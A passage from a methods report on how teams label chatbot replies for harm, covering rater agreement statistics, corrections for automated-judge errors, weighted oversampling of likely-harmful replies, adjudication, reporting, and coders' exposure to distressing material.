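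How the team picks replies for the check also matters. Both studies deliberately included many replies that the judge had flagged for uncommon behaviours. This is a sensible way to test rare codes, but the suicide study warns that its agreement figures describe a sample rich in difficult cases. Such a sample isn't suited to estimating sensitivity without further work. In the example, only 4 of the roughly 964 unflagged replies are harmful. If the team checked 32 flagged replies and 15 unflagged ones, it would have about a 6% chance of finding any harmful reply that the judge had missed, so it would usually conclude that the judge catches everything. Weighting each reply by the number of replies it represents removes the bias, but the estimate then depends on one or two replies, so the team has to read more of the unflagged ones.

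Some conclusions hold without a correction for the judge's errors. In the suicide study, the judge marked only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2.0%) as asking what was keeping the user from seeking it. If the judge's specificity on that field were .98, all 173 could be false positives. The true rate would then be even lower, and the conclusion that chatbots rarely ask would still hold. Missed questions would make the true rate higher, but only about 4% even if the judge missed half of them. A ranking of chatbots by how often they ask would be much less reliable.

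The correction can also make an estimate worse if the judge's error rates differ between the checked sample and the rest. In the audit of recommendations, the judge found advice to consult a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to caregivers and patients. Correcting for the judge's error rates, measured against the coders, changes these figures to about 26% and 99%. The 26% is not credible, because the error rates probably differ between answers to clinicians and answers to patients. The judge also finds this advice so often where a coder does not that the correction formula divides by about .40, which magnifies any mistake in its inputs. With enough labelled responses in each group, the team could estimate the error rates separately.

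A related method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require estimating the two error rates. People and the judge both label a random sample, and the team subtracts the judge's rate minus the human rate on that sample from the judge's overall rate. If the judge marks 71 of 2,000 sampled replies and people mark 40, the team lowers the judge's overall rate of 3.56% by 1.55 points, to about 2%. Guerdan and colleagues point out that this method also uses human labels as the standard, so it has the same problem with forced choices.

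Both corrections assume that the reference labels are correct. Suppose 30 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the coders mark 20 of them but miss the other 10, which overlook a hint of suicidal thoughts. A judge flags 24 of the 30, including 8 of the 10 that the coders missed, and no safe replies, so it reports a rate of 2.4%. Measured against the coders' labels, it caught 16 of 20 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 8 safe ones, for a sensitivity of .80 and a specificity of about .992. The formula then changes 2.4% to 2.0%, further from the true 3%, because it estimates the rate that the coders would have reported if they had read every reply.

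## Which method suits which use

A team should choose between measuring agreement and relying on discussion based on what it will do with the labels. McDonald and colleagues give the most direct guidance on this choice, comparing advice from methods textbooks with what researchers do. They drew 650 papers at random from CSCW and CHI, two conferences on how people use computers, and kept the 261 that relied mainly on qualitative methods. Of the 251 that explained their analysis, only 32, or about one in eight, reported an agreement statistic (the paper's abstract gives the figure as one in nine).

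Researchers reported an agreement statistic more often when their material came in countable pieces. They reported one in 18% of studies of existing content such as tweets (8 of 44 papers), 9% of interview studies and none of the 13 ethnographic studies. Some of these groups are small, but the pattern fits the reasons McDonald and colleagues give for and against measuring agreement.

### Reasons for and against a coefficient

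McDonald and colleagues advise against using an agreement coefficient when codes are only a step towards a theory, as in grounded theory, or when one researcher has knowledge that nobody else on the team shares. They also think it can do harm in research meant to challenge dominant views, because pressure to agree may exclude a minority's reading. They consider it unnecessary when the coding is easy.

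McDonald and colleagues favour a coefficient when several coders divide the material, apply a fixed codebook or want others to be able to repeat the work. A second coder also offers some protection against a researcher finding what she expected to find. For safety evaluations, the most important reason to use a coefficient is that the results are numbers. McDonald and colleagues see a "strong argument" for measuring agreement whenever findings depend on frequency counts.

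Their argument is sound. An interviewer who misreads one remark will probably still describe the same themes, but every safe reply that a coder wrongly marks as harmful adds one to the count. Some counts need an agreement check more than others. In a study of students' messages to ChatGPT, Ammari and colleagues found that apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of a student's return the following week, and that frustration was among the predictors of students giving up. Two coders would seldom disagree about an apology but could easily disagree about whether a student is frustrated, so the finding about frustration needs evidence of human agreement more.

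However, a coefficient alone doesn't show that a count is stable. The two raters with a kappa of .56 in the earlier example each marked 35 of 1,000 replies as harmful, so both would report 3.5%. Suppose that in another pair, one rater marks 50 replies and the other marks 35 of those 50. Their kappa is higher, at .82, but they would report 5.0% and 3.5%. A team that publishes a harm rate should therefore report the rate from each rater's labels as well as the coefficient.

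### Does a yes-or-no label need only one coder?

One careful reader can code a task that takes little interpretation, but a question with two possible answers can take a great deal. McDonald and colleagues write, "If the coding is binary, then the coding likely only requires one coder." They were thinking of easy tasks like their own, in which they recorded whether a paper mentioned a practice such as using Cohen's kappa.

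For *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), two annotators with graduate research experience labelled language models' responses as safe or dangerous. On the 45 responses both labelled, their kappa was .66. The paper says this exceeds conventional thresholds, but it is just below Krippendorff's lower limit of .667. With so few responses, the confidence interval is wide, at about .44 to .88 if the two labels were equally common. The annotators had to decide whether a response merely discussed a risk or made a dangerous action seem normal, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

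In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), by contrast, two annotators only had to say whether the model had complied with a request, partly complied or refused, and they agreed on all 100 responses. Another rule in McDonald's guidelines explains both results better: the more interpretation the coding requires, the more important it is to measure agreement.

A team that isn't sure how much interpretation its question requires can have two people label 50 replies before choosing a method. Even if they agree on all 50, they could still disagree on up to about 6% of similar replies. The 50 should include plenty that are probably harmful, because agreement on recipes and plain refusals is no evidence that one coder is enough.

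### Six uses of harm labels

| Use | Suitable method | Conditions | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering types of harm | Split coding with discussion | Varied replies, coders who know the users, a record of decisions | The team treats its list as complete, or later counts labels that nobody checked |
| Estimating a harm rate | Double coding of a random or weighted sample, single coding of the rest | A frozen codebook and enough harmful replies in the sample | Raters share a mistake, which the coefficient doesn't detect |
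| Comparing models | Random assignment within each model, with some double coding for each | Coders don't know which model wrote a reply | Coders make more errors on one model's replies than on the other's |
| Building reference labels | Independent double coding, then adjudication | Some replies with known answers, and a way to record that both labels are defensible | An automated judge scores well by copying the raters' bias |
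| Reviewing rare, severe outputs | Two independent readers, either of whom can send a reply to a specialist | Readers trained to recognise the harm | Both readers overlook the same sign, or false alarms overwhelm the specialist |
| Recording how groups judge harm | Many independent raters from each group, with no adjudication | Instructions that ask for the rater's own view | A few raters stand in for a whole group, or an average hides its view |

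Split coding suits discovery because the team reads more replies for the same effort. Suppose a kind of harm occurs in one reply in 500, and the coders have time for 1,000 readings. If they split the work, they have an 86% chance of reading at least one example. If they double-code 500 replies, the chance is 63%. Even if each coder recognises an example only half the time, they are still more likely to find the harm by splitting the work (63% against 53%). The team should describe what it found without saying how common it is.

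In a review for severe outputs, one missed reply may matter more than many false alarms. Suppose each reader catches 80% of severe replies and the readers' misses are unrelated. A majority vote among three readers catches 90%. If two readers can each send a reply to a specialist, they catch 96% and the total reading falls by a third. But if each also wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, the specialist will receive nearly 400 false alarms from 10,000 replies. The readers' kappa may be low, but that is acceptable here because the specialist makes the final decision.

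When a team wants to know how groups judge harm, disagreement between raters is part of the result. Asking raters to resolve it would erase what the team set out to record, so McDonald's warning about minority readings applies most directly to this use. Discussion can still help before the rating starts, for instance if members of each group review the wording of the question.

### How to find enough harmful replies to check

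Suppose 350 of 10,000 replies (3.5%) are harmful. If two raters each code the same random 200, they will read only about seven harmful replies, though chance could easily make it three or twelve. If one rater marks seven as harmful and the other confirms five of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share confirmed is about .36 to .92. The remaining replies provide evidence about false alarms but almost none about whether the raters recognise harm.

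Shaffer and Ruis recommend test sets of 80 to 100 items, which at this rate would contain about three harmful replies. They suggest filling part of the test set with items that the first rater marked positive, then using a statistic they call rho to judge whether kappa for the whole dataset is above a chosen threshold. This gives the raters more positive cases to compare, but because the first rater already marked all the added items positive, the team will learn a lot about her false alarms and little about the harm she missed.

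The team can instead pick likely harmful replies with a rough score that doesn't depend on either rater. Suppose an automated judge flags 500 of the 10,000 replies, and 280 of those are harmful. The other 70 harmful replies are among the 9,500 unflagged ones. If the team draws 250 flagged and 500 unflagged replies at random, it can expect about 144 harmful replies, compared with about 26 in a random sample of 750 from all 10,000.

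Because harmful replies are now far too common in the sample, the team has to reweight its results. It drew half of the flagged replies, so each one represents two. Each unflagged reply represents 19. The raters might label them as follows:

| | Both say harmful | Only one says harmful | Both say safe | Each reply represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (250) | 125 | 30 | 95 | 2 |
| Unflagged (500) | 2 | 4 | 494 | 19 |

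Without the weights, agreement on the harmful class is (2 × 127) / (2 × 127 + 34), or .88. With them, the 127 replies that both raters labeled harmful represent 288 replies, and the 34 they disagreed on represent 136, so agreement is 576/712, or .81. If each rater gave the harmful label in half of the disagreements, the weights also lower each rater's harm rate from 19.2% to 3.6%.

The general formula for the rate is:

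estimated rate = Σ(yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the team selected reply i, and yᵢ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. The formula works only if every reply has some chance of selection. If the team double-codes only flagged replies, no weighting can account for the harmful replies that the judge didn't flag.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a Pinterest system that estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. Using risk scores to choose items raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times in three policy areas. But favouring high-risk items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, moderate weighting by risk score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than weighting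 by views alone, while extreme weighting made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did. Under extreme weighting, a few low-score items represent so much of the content that the estimate depends on whether one of them is a violation.

In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) found a smaller benefit when they simulated the task of estimating how many toxic comments a keyword filter had missed. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of the comments that passed the filter. Grouping comments by a classifier's score before sampling reduced the labelling needed by up to half, though the worst way of grouping did no better than random sampling. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still label every sampled comment.

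Both studies measured the precision of rates, and oversampling can improve the precision of agreement statistics less. In the example, the interval for the weighted .81 is about .7 to .9, only slightly narrower than a random sample of 750 would give. Most of the uncertainty comes from the six unflagged replies that at least one person marked as harmful. Oversampling is still worthwhile because it provides 144 harmful replies, which is enough to compare agreement across a few kinds of harm, while 26 would be too few.

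### A combined procedure for 10,000 replies

Discussion and double coding work well together if the team uses discussion to write the rules and independent labels to test them. Four coders could handle the 10,000 replies like this:

1. **Develop the codebook by discussion.** All four read about 100 similar replies from outside the 10,000, label them privately, and then compare their reasons and write the rules.
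2. **Freeze the codebook.** The team also decides what level of agreement it needs and why. McDonald and colleagues suggest registering such a target publicly before the analysis.
3. **Double-code fresh replies.** The coders label the 750 sampled replies, which nobody on the team has discussed, for the same reason that the audit of treatment recommendations kept its test responses separate. Halpin advises rotating the pairs, so that A works with B, then B with C and so on, and having someone who isn't coding run the calculation.
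4. **Report agreement for each class, with intervals.** If agreement is too low, the team discusses the disputed replies, revises the codebook and tests it on a new sample.
5. **Assign the remaining 9,250 replies at random.** Each coder receives a similar share from every model, which prevents a strict coder from making one model look worse. A random 10% also go to a second coder, and nobody knows which ones.
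6. **Adjudicate the disagreements.** Someone who labelled neither copy of a disputed reply decides its final label.
7. **Keep the original labels.** The team stores the adjudicated labels in a separate column.

If the first test in step 4 fails, Halpin would let the coders recode the same replies with the revised codebook. Shaffer and Ruis instead move those replies into the training material, which is better if the coefficient is to count as evidence. The team should also report every attempt, because a codebook that isn't good enough but has a 20% chance of passing each test by luck has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three tests.

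Step 5 includes the hidden overlap because good agreement on 750 replies doesn't guarantee good agreement on the rest. Shaffer and Ruis compare assuming that it does to measuring 100 students at the University of Wisconsin and announcing the average height of everyone in the state. Random sampling and an interval address most of their concern, but coders may take extra care during a test or get tired later. Halpin suggests repeating the agreement check after every quarter of the data and randomly reviewing at least 10% of the rest. The second coder shouldn't see the first label.

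Adjudicators need checking too, which requires giving them some replies on which the coders agreed. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two annotators disagreed on 18 of 60 replies from one model. A third annotator then received 20 replies, including ten on which the first two had agreed, without knowing which those were. If an adjudicator often rejects labels that both coders chose, either the coders share a mistake or the adjudicator is applying a different rule.

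Two recent studies show why the original labels matter. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people labelled each item, and the researchers recorded the final labels separately and left the individual ones unchanged. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) uses the labels from before adjudication as its main evidence for an automated detector. The rule for settling disputes was based on much the same feature as an automated check in the study, so adjudication would have brought the labels closer to the check's results without adding independent evidence that either was right.

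Only 1,675 of the 10,000 replies will have had two readings, so replacing the disputed labels and recounting would correct mistakes in that part of the data and leave them in the rest. To estimate the final harm rate, the team can instead measure how much adjudication changed the weighted rate among the twice-read replies and adjust the overall rate by that amount, much as it would correct an automated judge. The team should also avoid rereading only the replies marked harmful, because that would push the rate down.

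### What a report should disclose

Many papers leave out basic facts about their coding. In McDonald's review, 130 of the 251 papers didn't say how many people had analysed the data, and 85 gave no number of coders, no agreement statistic and no description of how the coders reached agreement. What readers need to know depends on the method:

- **Double coding:** who the raters were, how the team chose the items, the table of raw counts, the coefficient with its interval, each rater's harm rate and how many rounds of testing there were.
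- **Split coding with discussion:** how the team assigned replies, how many it discussed and changed, whether coders reread earlier replies after a rule changed, and a plain statement that most labels come from one person.
- **Adjudication:** who decided, what that person could see, how many labels changed and what the results would be with the original labels.
- **The combined procedure:** all of the above, plus the sampling weights and the agreement on the hidden overlap.

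*Beyond Belief* handles two of these points well. It states that it has no estimate of human agreement for one of its models, because only one annotator graded that model's replies. For the model that two people graded, it recalculates the main result with each annotator's grades and finds the same direction and approximate size. This check is more informative than an agreement coefficient for readers who only want to know whether the conclusion depends on who did the grading.

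Teams should also report which samples they dropped. *AURA-Eval* removed eight, four because the scenario was ambiguous and four because more than one label was defensible. That is reasonable for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but a team estimating a harm rate should keep such samples, because real users receive replies like these too.

### The cost in time and distress

The table compares three ways of labelling the 10,000 replies, assuming each reading takes one minute. It leaves out time spent in meetings and on the codebook.

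| Method | Readings | Hours | Readings of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split coding | 10,000 | 167 | 350 |
| Combined procedure | 11,675 | 195 | about 515 |
| Full double coding | 20,000 | 333 | 700 |

The combined procedure takes 28 hours more than split coding, while full double coding takes 167 hours more. The extra 28 hours are worthwhile for estimating the harm rate. Full double coding makes more sense when the team will act on individual labels, as it does with reference labels.

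Each extra reading may also expose someone to distressing material. Oversampling makes this worse for the coders, because about one reply in five will be harmful instead of one in 29. Counting harmful replies understates the burden, since a user's message about suicide can upset a coder even when the chatbot answers it well. The team can mix harmful replies with ordinary ones, limit session length and let coders skip a subject without explaining why.

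Pinterest limits people's exposure to harmful content by having a language model label most of the content. According to Dobi and colleagues, trained professionals check a smaller part under safeguards for their wellbeing. Fewer people then read harmful content, but the results depend more on those people's labels.

McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that not every researcher can find or pay a second coder. Halpin says that teams without the resources for a rigorous agreement process should use other evidence of quality, such as a clear account of how they collected their data. This advice suits a study that describes kinds of harm, but a small team that wants to publish a harm rate can ask an outside colleague to label replies for one day. At a minute each, the colleague could label about 400. If the team oversamples replies that are likely to be harmful, those labels would give a rough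 estimate of agreement, with a wide uncertainty interval.
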